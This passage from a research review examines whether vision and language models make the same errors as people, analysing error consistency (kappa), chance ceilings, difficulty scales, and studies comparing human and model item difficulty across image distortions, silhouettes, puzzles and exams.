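The formula also assumes that a model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, because option "B" has no fixed meaning across questions. But models often prefer certain positions in the list, and a shared preference would raise CAPA. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) avoids the assumption in a comparison of GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong option against how often they do so after random reshuffling that preserves each model's distribution of wrong answers. One comparison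 had only 12 shared errors, too few for the overlap to be statistically significant.

Larger samples suggest that models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models from HELM, a public collection of test results. Its baseline estimate was that when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend after making that correction.

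*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares the probabilities that Qwen and LLaMA models gave the three wrong options on exam questions with the shares of students who chose them. It uses 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. For the models in the main comparison, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 when a model saw all the options and picked a letter, but only between 0.13 and 0.18 when the text of each option was scored separately. The apparent similarity to students therefore depends heavily on how an evaluator obtains the probabilities.

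When the models answered incorrectly, they chose the students' most common wrong answer about 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random wrong choice. To judge whether that is human-like, we would need to know how often a student who errs picks the most common wrong answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so 46% of the students who err choose the most common one. If that question is typical, the models pick the most common wrong answer at least as often as a student who errs does. The example also shows a problem with the paper's alignment score, which divides the popularity of the model's wrong answer by that of the most popular wrong answer. A random wrong choice would score 0.72 on average on this question. The smallest models scored 0.73 to 0.76 over the full set, but those scores are hard to interpret without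 a chance level for the same questions.

### Putting distortions on one scale of human difficulty

All these measures change with difficulty, but the settings of different distortions don't show which is harder, for example whether a given amount of blur is harder than a given amount of noise. In a March 2026 study, Xu, Dickens and colleagues therefore ordered 65 conditions from the model-vs-human data by how much each reduced human accuracy.

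They first converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), because raw accuracies bunch up near 100%. They then calculated Glass's delta for each condition:

Δ = (mean logit when distorted − mean logit when undistorted) / standard deviation when undistorted

On undistorted images, the mean logit was about 2.14, which corresponds to 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was about 0.28. If everyone scored 75% on a distorted set, its logit would be 1.10 and its delta about −3.7. At 50% accuracy, delta would be about −7.6. Dividing by the undistorted standard deviation keeps the unit the same for every condition. Dividing by each condition's own standard deviation would make a distortion that affected people very unevenly look milder than it was.

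A statistical clustering method divided the scores into four ranges. The "reference" range contains undistorted and barely distorted images, "near" contains moderately harder ones, and "far" contains those where accuracy drops steeply. The "extreme" range covers the conditions where people did no better than chance, and the researchers left it out when comparing models. The far range is the least clearly defined because the original experiments included few conditions at that level.

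In the near range, people missed many of the same images and often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that certain images lead people to specific mistakes. In the far range, error consistency fell, and agreement on the wrong answer fell faster. But at very low contrast, people largely recognised the same images, though they chose different wrong answers for the rest.

The team then used class-level error divergence to test whether difficulty or distortion type had more influence on people's confusions. Conditions in the same difficulty range had more similar error patterns than conditions in different ranges, with an effect size of −0.60 (a negative value means greater similarity within groups). Grouping by distortion type gave only −0.16, so difficulty appears to shape human error profiles more than distortion type does. However, conditions of similar difficulty also produce similar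 numbers of errors, and divergence is lower when there are few errors. The team acknowledges that some of the similarity in the near range may therefore be due to chance, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

For the model comparison, the researchers averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. They tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring regions, vision transformers, which can relate distant regions from the start, and vision-language models. The order depended on difficulty:

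| Range | Result |
|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models and convolutional networks both closer to people than vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models and vision transformers at a similar level, both closer to people than convolutional networks |

The paper's introduction reverses the table's order of convolutional networks and vision transformers. The abstract, the reported rankings and the significance tests all support the order in the table.

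Unequal accuracy could explain part of the result in the far range. For example, convolutional networks did badly on strongly blurred images, which limits the error consistency they could reach. But low accuracy doesn't limit misclassification agreement in this way, and theirs was still very low in the far range under every distortion. The accuracy gap is therefore unlikely to be the only reason they ranked last.

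It is less clear that architecture is responsible. The vision-language models had also learned from far more data, and the "vision transformer" group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional design. Xu, Dickens and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of architecture and training. No model came close to the human-human ceiling on the combined score, although several approached it in the near range on misclassification agreement alone. When one of those models and a person failed on the same moderately distorted image, they often gave the same wrong answer, but they still failed on different images more often than two people did.

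## What shared errors show about strategies in vision

Error consistency was introduced to test whether two observers use the same strategy, but kappa measures only how much their errors overlap. Inferring a shared or different strategy from kappa requires further argument, and both high and low values can mislead.

### From errors to strategies

Geirhos and colleagues reason that two observers with the same strategy should find the same images easy or hard. Similar errors are therefore necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, because different strategies can produce the same errors, just as different sorting algorithms can return identical lists. Elsewhere in the paper, they go further and treat a kappa above zero as a sign of similar strategies, zero as a sign of independent ones, and a negative value as a sign of inverse ones.

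Bad labels alone can produce a sizeable kappa. If five of 100 images are mislabelled, both observers may be marked wrong on all five. If each is right on 90% of the other 95 images, and their errors there are independent, kappa is about 0.31, entirely because of the bad labels. If the five images are instead labelled correctly but too blurred for anyone to recognise, and both observers guess among 16 categories, kappa is about 0.27.

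The wrong answers help separate these two cases. Two people guessing at an unreadable image will usually give different answers, but they will tend to give the same "wrong" answer for a mislabelled image, because that answer is the true one. High misclassification agreement is therefore a reason to check the labels before concluding that two observers share a misunderstanding. *LAION-C* leaves out images that contain objects from a second category or require particular cultural knowledge, to try to prevent such problems.

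It also helps to compare human-model agreement with the human-human ceiling, the level of agreement between people, because bad labels and unreadable images raise both. These flaws can't easily explain why people share more errors with one another than with a model, but they can make a model look more human-like than it would on clean images.

Two observers may also share errors because they use different cues that usually point to the same answer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues raise this possibility for convolutional networks, which rely heavily on texture yet share many errors with people on moderately distorted photographs. Texture and shape often go together in photographs, so an observer that relies on texture and one that relies on shape could still fail on the same images. Or people may themselves use texture when it is available. Under strong blur, the networks' error consistency with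 people fell almost to zero, while people still shared errors with one another. Both explanations fit this result, because people who use texture may switch to shape once the texture is gone. The result does show that agreement on moderately distorted images need not carry over to harder ones.

A low kappa is also weaker evidence of different strategies than the 2020 paper claimed. Geirhos and colleagues state that zero error consistency implies that two observers are not using the same strategy. But two observers could find exactly the same images hard and differ only in how hard an image must be before they fail. If one gets the easiest 80% right and the other the easiest 95%, their kappa is only 0.35. Klein and colleagues make the same point about models that are more accurate than people, which may get lower similarity scores only because they make fewer errors.

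Random slips lower kappa as well. Two people may recognise objects in the same way, but if one blinks or clicks the wrong icon, the other is no more likely to get that image wrong. A low kappa is good evidence of different strategies only when the accuracies are close and most errors are not slips.

### The 2020 experiments

Geirhos and colleagues used existing answers from ten people to three kinds of altered image: 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. The brief display and the 16 categories were the same as in the later model-vs-human benchmark. Ordinary photographs served as a baseline, with answers from two people. They mainly compared the human answers with those of 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

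The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into earlier processing. Its designers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain pathway that supports object recognition. It led Brain-Score at the time, so it was a natural candidate for human-like errors. On cue-conflict images, the average kappas were:

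| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Every pair of people shared more errors with each other than CORnet-S shared with any person. Across the 16 networks, accuracy on ImageNet explained only 0.1% of the variation in error consistency with people on cue-conflict images and 0.3% on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

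The line drawings are poor evidence for this conclusion, because ResNet-50 was so inaccurate on them that kappa could not have exceeded about 0.05. The same problem can affect cue-conflict images, because a network is marked wrong when it names the texture instead of the shape. If people were right 80% of the time and a network 20%, kappa could be at most 0.12, and a score of 0.068 would be more than half the maximum.

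On silhouettes the accuracies were closer, averaging 0.75 for people and 0.54 for the networks, so kappa could be at most about 0.56. This was the only set on which more accurate networks had significantly higher error consistency with people. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both about 96% accurate, which almost completely avoids the problem of unequal accuracy but leaves few errors to compare. The more accurate networks made slightly less human-like errors on these photographs.

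The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 is more reliable, because unequal accuracy can lower kappa but can't raise it to 0.711. CORnet-S did not err noticeably differently from a standard network, despite its recurrent connections and high Brain-Score. This does not prove that the two networks share a strategy. They were trained on the same images, and Qian and colleagues found that converting 1,000 ImageNet categories into 16 can itself add shared errors.

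It is still plausible that these networks use different strategies from people. In separate experiments with cue-conflict images, people mostly name the shape, while ImageNet-trained networks mostly name the texture. This is more direct evidence than a low kappa because the experimenter chose which answer each cue pointed to.

### Blurring the model's input

A more recent case shows that a human-like error score can lead researchers to the wrong explanation. In 2023, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos reported that Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, made the most human-like errors measured so far on the model-vs-human benchmark. They suggested that the cause might be its training to generate images, or the noise used in that training. This mattered to vision scientists, who disagree about whether the brain recognises objects with the help of an internal model that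 could generate what it sees.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. The researchers shrank the input images in the same way for OpenCLIP, a classifier that does not generate images, and in another test blurred them instead, both without retraining the model.

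| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, unchanged | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shape bias is the share of cue-conflict images on which an observer names the shape, excluding images on which it names neither the shape nor the texture. Shrinking the images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency above Imagen's and to close most of the gap between their shape biases. So Imagen's scores are not evidence that generating images leads to human-like recognition, though they don't rule it out.

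Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which by itself makes a higher kappa possible. This drop in accuracy is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Imagen was almost exactly as accurate as people and had a kappa of only 0.31.

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it gives the model roughly the detail that people could use. The eye's optics and early visual processing both remove fine detail, especially when an image is shown for only 200 milliseconds. To test this explanation, they built a filter from measurements, published in 1979, of how much contrast people need to detect patterns of different fineness. The filter raised OpenCLIP's error consistency to 0.365, about the same as the best blur. The blur strength was chosen for its benchmark score, but the filter's measurements came from a separate experiment, so the gain is unlikely to be just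 a result of tuning to the benchmark.

If this account is right, part of the gap between people and models comes from differences in what they can see in the picture. Two observers could use the same strategy and still fail on different images because one saw the image more sharply. An evaluator can check for this by matching the inputs before comparing the errors. But the result applies to brief displays. With more time, people see more detail and make fewer errors, and slips account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

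### Distortions that models have not seen

Another drawback of testing recent models with blur and noise is that those trained on images from the web have probably already seen many blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* therefore uses six artificial distortions that are rare online, each at five strengths. The paper tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

The table compares the average person with EVA-G, the most accurate model. The last column gives the highest kappa that two observers with those accuracies could reach on that distortion.

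| Distortion | Average person | EVA-G | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (tiles replaced by small pictures of similar colour) | 51% | 49% | 0.96 |
| Glitched (shifted strips and colours) | 71% | 71% | 0.99 |
| Vertical lines (image redrawn in short strokes) | 44% | 54% | 0.80 |
| Stickers (patches of other images on top) | 29% | 53% | 0.53 |
| Geometric shapes (overlapping figures on top) | 34% | 81% | 0.22 |
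| Luminance checkerboard (alternating bright and dark squares) | 53% | 97% | 0.06 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0 to 0.4 for the models' kappas with people, but the caption of the figure that plots them gives 0.15 to 0.45. The paper concludes that recent models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that better performance now indicates less human-like vision.

The kappas don't support the second claim. *LAION-C* reports that their range matches the one found for older models, which would mean no change rather than a decline. The comparison with older models is also rough. *LAION-C* describes comparing each model with the full list of human answers. If that list combines all five distortion strengths, the differences in difficulty between them will raise kappa, a problem the model-vs-human benchmark avoids. The large accuracy gaps on the last two distortions,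 however, lower kappa. Mosaic and glitched images would allow a much fairer comparison, because EVA-G and the average person were about equally accurate on them.

The sticker images are better evidence of a difference in strategy. At the highest strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly. The authors suspect that these models use the background that remains visible, which people apparently use less. The authors did not test this, for example by replacing the background and checking whether the answers changed.

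### The 2026 Gestalt study

Athreya and Malladi studied more recent models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their August 2026 paper is about Gestalt grouping, the way people perceive separate marks or an incomplete outline as a whole. One of its four tasks uses 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2020 experiments, with the same ten people's answers. As the first section reported, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those also reached the human-human ceiling of 0.489:

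| Model | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.76 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.85 | 0.493 |
| People | 0.72 | 0.489 |

The other 30 had a median kappa of 78% of the ceiling. This contrasts with the 2020 finding that networks shared hardly any errors with people on some images, and with Xu, Dickens and colleagues' finding that no model came close to the ceiling. But those studies tested older models and mostly other kinds of image. A black silhouette has no texture inside the outline, so it can't show whether a model would rely more on texture than on shape when both are available.

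With 80 images, a single answer can change whether a model reaches the ceiling. If GPT-5.4 Pro had missed one more silhouette that all ten people recognised, its kappa would have fallen from 0.493 to about 0.46. The same change would have put GPT-5.5 just below the ceiling too. The analysis also leaves out six silhouettes for which GPT-5.4 Pro gave no usable answer.

Even the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, includes the ceiling, so it extends at least 0.10 below the estimate. Eighteen other models scored no more than 0.10 below the ceiling, and with intervals of that size, many of them could match people as well as some of the four do. The highest of 45 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck, so Claude Opus 4.6 would probably score somewhat lower on a new set of silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi therefore describe its result as parity with people,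 not superiority.

The models also answered in different ways. Language models replied in text. Image encoders turn a picture into a list of numbers, so the researchers fitted a simple classifier to those numbers using the other 80 silhouettes. ResNet-50 reached 74% accuracy with this classifier, while the 2020 networks, which used their original ImageNet categories, averaged 54%. Some of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from how the researchers obtained the answers.

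### Why one task did not predict another

In the other three tasks, models picked the odd one out of three colours, picked the odd one out of three objects, and counted the colours of dots in a scatterplot. Model rankings on the four tasks agreed only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6, which led on silhouettes, matched people's choice of the odd object in 40% of cases, but always choosing the first object would have matched it in 39%. GPT-5.5 did best on the odd-object task, at 56%.

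One likely reason is that the tasks depend on different information. Comparing colours requires precise colour values, and comparing objects requires some knowledge of what they are. Among the encoders, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, was best on colours, and CLIP, which learned from images with captions, was best on objects. Neither did especially well on the other's task. A model can therefore represent one kind of similarity much as people do, but not the other.

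Another reason is that the counting task had only 40 images and the colour task 120, and random error in two rankings makes them agree less than they would with more data.

The correlations also differ from kappa because they are based on how often a model gave the most common human answer or, for counting, the correct number. Kappa could be calculated only for silhouettes, the one task with both correct answers that don't depend on people and a record of which people got each item wrong. Agreement with people's answers varied by task in this study. Testing whether shared errors also vary by task would require a second task with individual human answers, which Athreya and Malladi did not have.

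### Whether more capable models err more like people

Evidence from brain recordings suggests that image models become more similar to biological vision as their accuracy rises, but only up to a point. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) divided models by their accuracy on ImageNet. Among the less accurate ones, higher accuracy and more training data went with a closer match to neural activity. The most accurate ones were poor models of primate vision, and no feature of their design explained the differences between them. Qian and colleagues also found a negative correlation between accuracy and similarity to macaques. But both studies measured internal activity, and a model's activity may become less brain-like without its errors becoming less human-like.

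The silhouette results are more favourable to capable models. Median kappa was 0.30 for the encoders, 0.35 for the small open vision-language models and 0.44 for the commercial ones. Across all 45 models, the more accurate ones tended to make somewhat more human-like errors, with many exceptions (the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa was 0.38). The three groups differ in training data and in how they gave their answers, as well as in capability.

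Comparing successive model versions from one company removes some of those differences. The table lists kappas from the same 80 silhouettes, ordered by version number.

| Model line | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| GPT | 5: 0.47; 5.1: 0.43; 5.2: 0.46; 5.4: 0.54; 5.5: 0.51 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5: 0.43; 4.6: 0.59; 4.7: 0.33; 4.8: 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5: 0.44; 4.6: 0.47; 5: 0.32 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5: 0.34; 3: 0.48; 3.5: 0.44 |
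| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 0.37; 3.1: 0.48 |

The newest GPT and Gemini models score higher than the oldest ones in the table, but the newest Claude models score lower. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, but the drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is large. Accuracy rose only from 62 to 65 of 80 images between those versions, so it can't account for much of the drop. Something else changed which silhouettes the model missed, but the scores aren't enough to identify it.

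Once models are more accurate than people, arithmetic also starts to limit how closely their errors can match human errors. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency that any set of answers could reach on the model-vs-human benchmark. This limit is highest at an accuracy of 67%, where it is 0.674. It can exceed the 0.43 between people because an ideal set of answers fails exactly where most people fail, while each real person also makes errors that others don't. The limit falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a model that keeps improving must eventually score as less human-like.

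Wolff and colleagues believe the conflict is more than arithmetic, because a model that outperforms people must be using features that people do not use. That seems likely for the nearly covered objects in *LAION-C*, but elsewhere a model could beat people by using the same features and making fewer slips or seeing them more clearly. Kappa can't distinguish these explanations on images that the model almost always gets right. An evaluator would need images that are hard enough to bring the model's accuracy down to the human level but still contain the cues under study.

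## Whether language models find the same questions hard

Studies of language models often compare item difficulty instead of individual errors. Item difficulty is how often, or how slowly, a group of observers answers an item correctly. Kappa also reflects whether the same items are hard for people and a model, but a difficulty comparison can use graded values for both. Quiz platforms and exam boards also already hold human results for thousands of questions.

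### Estimating difficulty

For people, the simplest estimate is the share who answer correctly. It depends on who those people are, because a question that medical students find hard may be easy for doctors. If different people answer different questions, a difference in skill can also look like a difference in difficulty. Item response theory deals with this by estimating each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

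probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − skill))

Someone whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With one more unit of skill the chance is 73%, and with one unit less it is 27%.

*Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which applied item response theory to people and question-answering systems together, points out a weakness of a single difficulty scale. If it places a history question above a science question, the history question counts as harder for everyone, including historians. A researcher who suspects that people and models find different questions hard should therefore estimate difficulty separately for each group.

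Response time can reveal differences between items that everyone answers correctly. Language researchers often compare reading time with a model's surprisal, which is how improbable each word is according to the model. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) treats both measures as indirect and tests comprehension with questions instead.

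Disagreement between human markers is different from difficulty, although the two can look alike. For short written answers, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on an item and how well models marked it.

For models, researchers can ask the same question several times. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, did this with 100 short brainteasers. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering, gave the right answer 80.3% of the time, but it was right every time on only 74.0% of the questions. (Tang describes ten runs per question but also 300 answers per model, and the scores for each type of question fit three runs.)

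Repeated runs show how reliable one model is. But *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that one model's errors reflect both the difficulty of an item and that model's own weaknesses. Averaging over many models reduces this problem, as long as the models are not all closely related.

### What lowers a rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly people and models order the items. For n items without ties, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks, it is

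ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. In this invented example, each model answered eight questions ten times.

| Question | People correct | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% | 100% |
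| 6 | 45% | 60% | 100% |
| 7 | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| 8 | 15% | 30% | 90% |

Model A only swaps neighbouring questions, so every d is 1 and ρ = 1 − 48/504 ≈ 0.90. If the test had contained only questions 1 to 4, the same answers would give ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. The model is just as human-like on these four questions, but they span a narrower range of difficulty, so small swaps lower ρ more.

Model B fails only on the question that people find hardest. No other single failure would match the human order of difficulty more closely, but ρ is only 0.58 because the other seven questions are tied. Tied questions share their average rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. If the model had failed only on question 3, ρ would be −0.25.

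If a model answers each of many items once and misses a share q of them, ρ cannot exceed about √(3q(1 − q)). This limit is 0.87 for a model that misses half the items, 0.52 for one that misses 10%, and 0.38 for one that misses 5%. So a low correlation for a very accurate model may only mean that it made few errors.

### Whether models fail where people fail

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested this with Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession all point to *advocaat*. Nine native speakers provided three answers to each of 200 puzzles and were right 54% of the time. The models saw each puzzle six times, with the clues in every possible order. The table shows their accuracy by how many of the three human answers were correct.

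| Model | None correct (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often on the puzzles that people found hard. It solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, but it failed on them almost six times as often as on the puzzles that all three solved. Those 43 puzzles account for about half of its errors.

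Three answers per puzzle give only a rough measure of human difficulty. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, three chosen at random still have a 34% chance of all missing it. So some of the 43 are probably easier than those answers suggest.

Some of the same features also made puzzles easier for both people and models. The more often the answer appeared in Dutch news, the easier the puzzle was, with a correlation of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and from the best person who attempted all 200 puzzles usually fitted one or two of the clues, but the person left far more puzzles blank.

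Tuck and Verma (2025) measured human difficulty much more precisely in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, using data from 10,000 solvers for each of 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. Players form words from seven letters and must use one specified letter in every word. Across 2,710 solution words, the correlation between how often people missed a word and whether a model missed it was 0.28 to 0.36 for the Qwen3 models, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

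With so many solvers, random noise in the human results can't explain these modest correlations. The limit above may explain a small part. If each correlation uses one list of words per puzzle, GPT-5-mini, which found 68% of the words, could reach a correlation of at most about 0.81, and its actual correlation is half that. Some of the human players also used hints about the first letters and lengths of the missing words, which the models did not have.

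Exam questions produce similar correlations. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treated 21 language models as a class of students, fitted a Rasch model to their answers, and compared the resulting question difficulties with those from real students.

| Exam | Questions | Correlation with student difficulty | Questions that at least 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
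| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% |

The medical exam has the lowest correlation (0.13), but nearly every model solved three quarters of its questions. With so few failures to compare, the low correlation is weak evidence that medical students and models struggle with different questions. The SAT results use only three levels of difficulty (easy, medium and hard), so many questions are tied.

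Questions that were easy for students but hard for models were very rare. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that most models got wrong was between 0% and 1.3%, depending on the exam.

Amouyal and colleagues compared types of sentence instead of individual questions. They used seven structures that tend to mislead readers, including four kinds of garden-path sentence, which readers tend to misinterpret at first. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people believe that the man hunted the deer, although he may have been hunting something else. They collected 5,380 human answers, about half of them to easier versions of the sentences. Each word appeared for 0.4 seconds, and readers then had five seconds to answer a yes-or-no question. Readers were right only 28% of the time on the difficult versions. Guessing would give 50%,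 so most readers were probably misled, although late answers also counted as wrong.

Of the 31 models, o4-mini had the order of difficulty for the seven structures closest to the human one, with a correlation of 0.93. This is much higher than the Spelling Bee correlation, but it is based on only seven ranks. If all 31 orderings were random, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one matched the human order this well. The human order is also uncertain, because two neighbouring structures had accuracies of 28.0% and 29.7%, from about 400 answers each. The correlation generally rose with model size, which is more convincing. Even so, people and models could find the same structures hard without struggling with the same sentences.

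The study also shows that a model can be too strong to resemble people. The weakest models did badly on both the difficult and the easier version of a sentence, and the strongest did well on both. Models in between did worse on the difficult version, as people do. Amouyal and colleagues call this range a "sweet spot", and the model strength at which it began and ended depended on the sentence structure.

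### Whether models can predict what people find hard

Predicting how hard students will find a question is a separate ability from answering it. Li and colleagues gave the same 21 models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult students would find it. The models' predictions had an average correlation of only 0.28 with actual student difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34.

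Li and colleagues conclude that the models' own failures match student difficulty even less well than the models' predictions of it do. This is true of the best predictors, but for the average model both correlations with student difficulty are 0.28, averaged over the four exams.

Models also tend to underestimate how hard questions are. Li and colleagues found this for several leading models, and *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found it for GPT-5.4 on a reading and writing test. ConvBERT, an older type of language model, predicted difficulty better than any of the newer models in that comparison, so doing well on a test is evidently not enough to predict which questions others will find hard.

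The quality of the predictions varies greatly between tests. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.55 on the SAT maths questions. But when *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) asked it what percentage of American schoolchildren would solve various maths problems, its correlation with the real results was between 0.01 and 0.15, depending on the school year. The two studies used different questions and different ways of asking, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

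In Li and colleagues' experiments, asking a model to play a weaker student did not help much. It typically changed the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the simulated student still solved nearly everything the model could. Averaging predictions made for several student levels raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise, because the models did not convincingly imitate any one level.

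The predictions were also little help in finding a model's own errors. When a model got one question wrong and another right, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues interpret this as a lack of self-knowledge, but the test is indirect because the models were rating difficulty for students and had already been given the correct answer. A model that could predict its own errors perfectly might still score badly if students struggled with different questions.

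### Whether internal states encode human difficulty

A model may hold information about difficulty that it doesn't use when someone asks it for a prediction. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) looked for this information in 60 models in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. They used linear probes, which predict a problem's difficulty from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They fitted each probe to 80% of a set of problems with known difficulty and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating this until every problem had been in the test group.

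| Problems | Source of the difficulty ratings | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (maths competitions) | People's results | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (programming competitions) | People's results | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Language models' results | 0.58 |

The correlations for the competition problems are far higher than those for direct predictions. However, a probe learns from hundreds of rated problems, while the models in Li and colleagues' study received no examples, and the two sets of problems were different. A fair comparison would probe and question a model on the same problems, and include rated examples in the questions.

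Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how hard a problem is for humans better than how hard it is for other models. Their data can't establish this, because the human and model ratings are for different problems. School maths problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, and a narrow range lowers the correlation, as in the invented example. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need human and model ratings for the same problems.

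A successful probe also doesn't show what information the model uses. Harder competition problems may be longer or come from particular areas of maths, and a probe could rely on either. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the activations of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along the direction that the probe had found. Shifting them towards "easy" made the model more accurate and its answers shorter, partly because it no longer repeated itself until it ran out of space. So this direction affects the model's behaviour, but the effect may have more to do with repetition than with any judgement of difficulty.

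They also followed this model through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving maths problems correctly. As the model improved, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model-based difficulty became less accurate. One reason may be that human ratings stay valid as models change, whereas ratings based on older models' failures go out of date.

None of this means that the model fails where people fail, because it could recognise that people find a problem hard and still solve it.

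### Questions that are easy for people and hard for models

Ordinary exams contain few questions of this kind, so most examples come from quizzes, word games and tests that researchers designed to expose models' weaknesses.

An answer's obscurity can affect a model's accuracy more than people's. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada et al., 2025) compared three models with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o answered 95.0% correctly and players 41.6%, but players could buzz in before the question was complete and their skill is unknown, so it is more useful to compare types of question than overall accuracy. GPT-4o was wrong on 3.4% of questions whose answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% of those whose answer had no entry. Players' accuracy differed by little more than one percentage point between the two groups.

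Some of GPT-4o's extra errors may come from the scoring. Answers without a Wikipedia entry have more variant spellings, and when the researchers corrected for these, the gap fell from 27 percentage points to 9. The correction probably missed some variants.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) offers similar evidence, though from only five human participants. On the French trivia topics hardest for the models, people were more accurate than the models, and their accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions. The models stayed close to chance at every level. Accuracy that is already near chance on beginner questions can't fall much further, so the lack of decline mainly shows that the models had learned little about those topics.

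Sugiura and colleagues also report that models do worse on questions with numerical answers, such as how many US states have a coastline. The evidence is clear for Sarashina2, a Japanese model, which scored 83.7% on these questions and 91.8% overall. The evidence is weak for GPT-4o, whose drop from 95.0% overall to 92.2% amounts to about four extra errors on 141 questions. Players scored 39.7% on numerical questions, close to their average. The best models no longer consistently struggle with counting. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking answered every counting question in Tang's set correctly, although there were only five.

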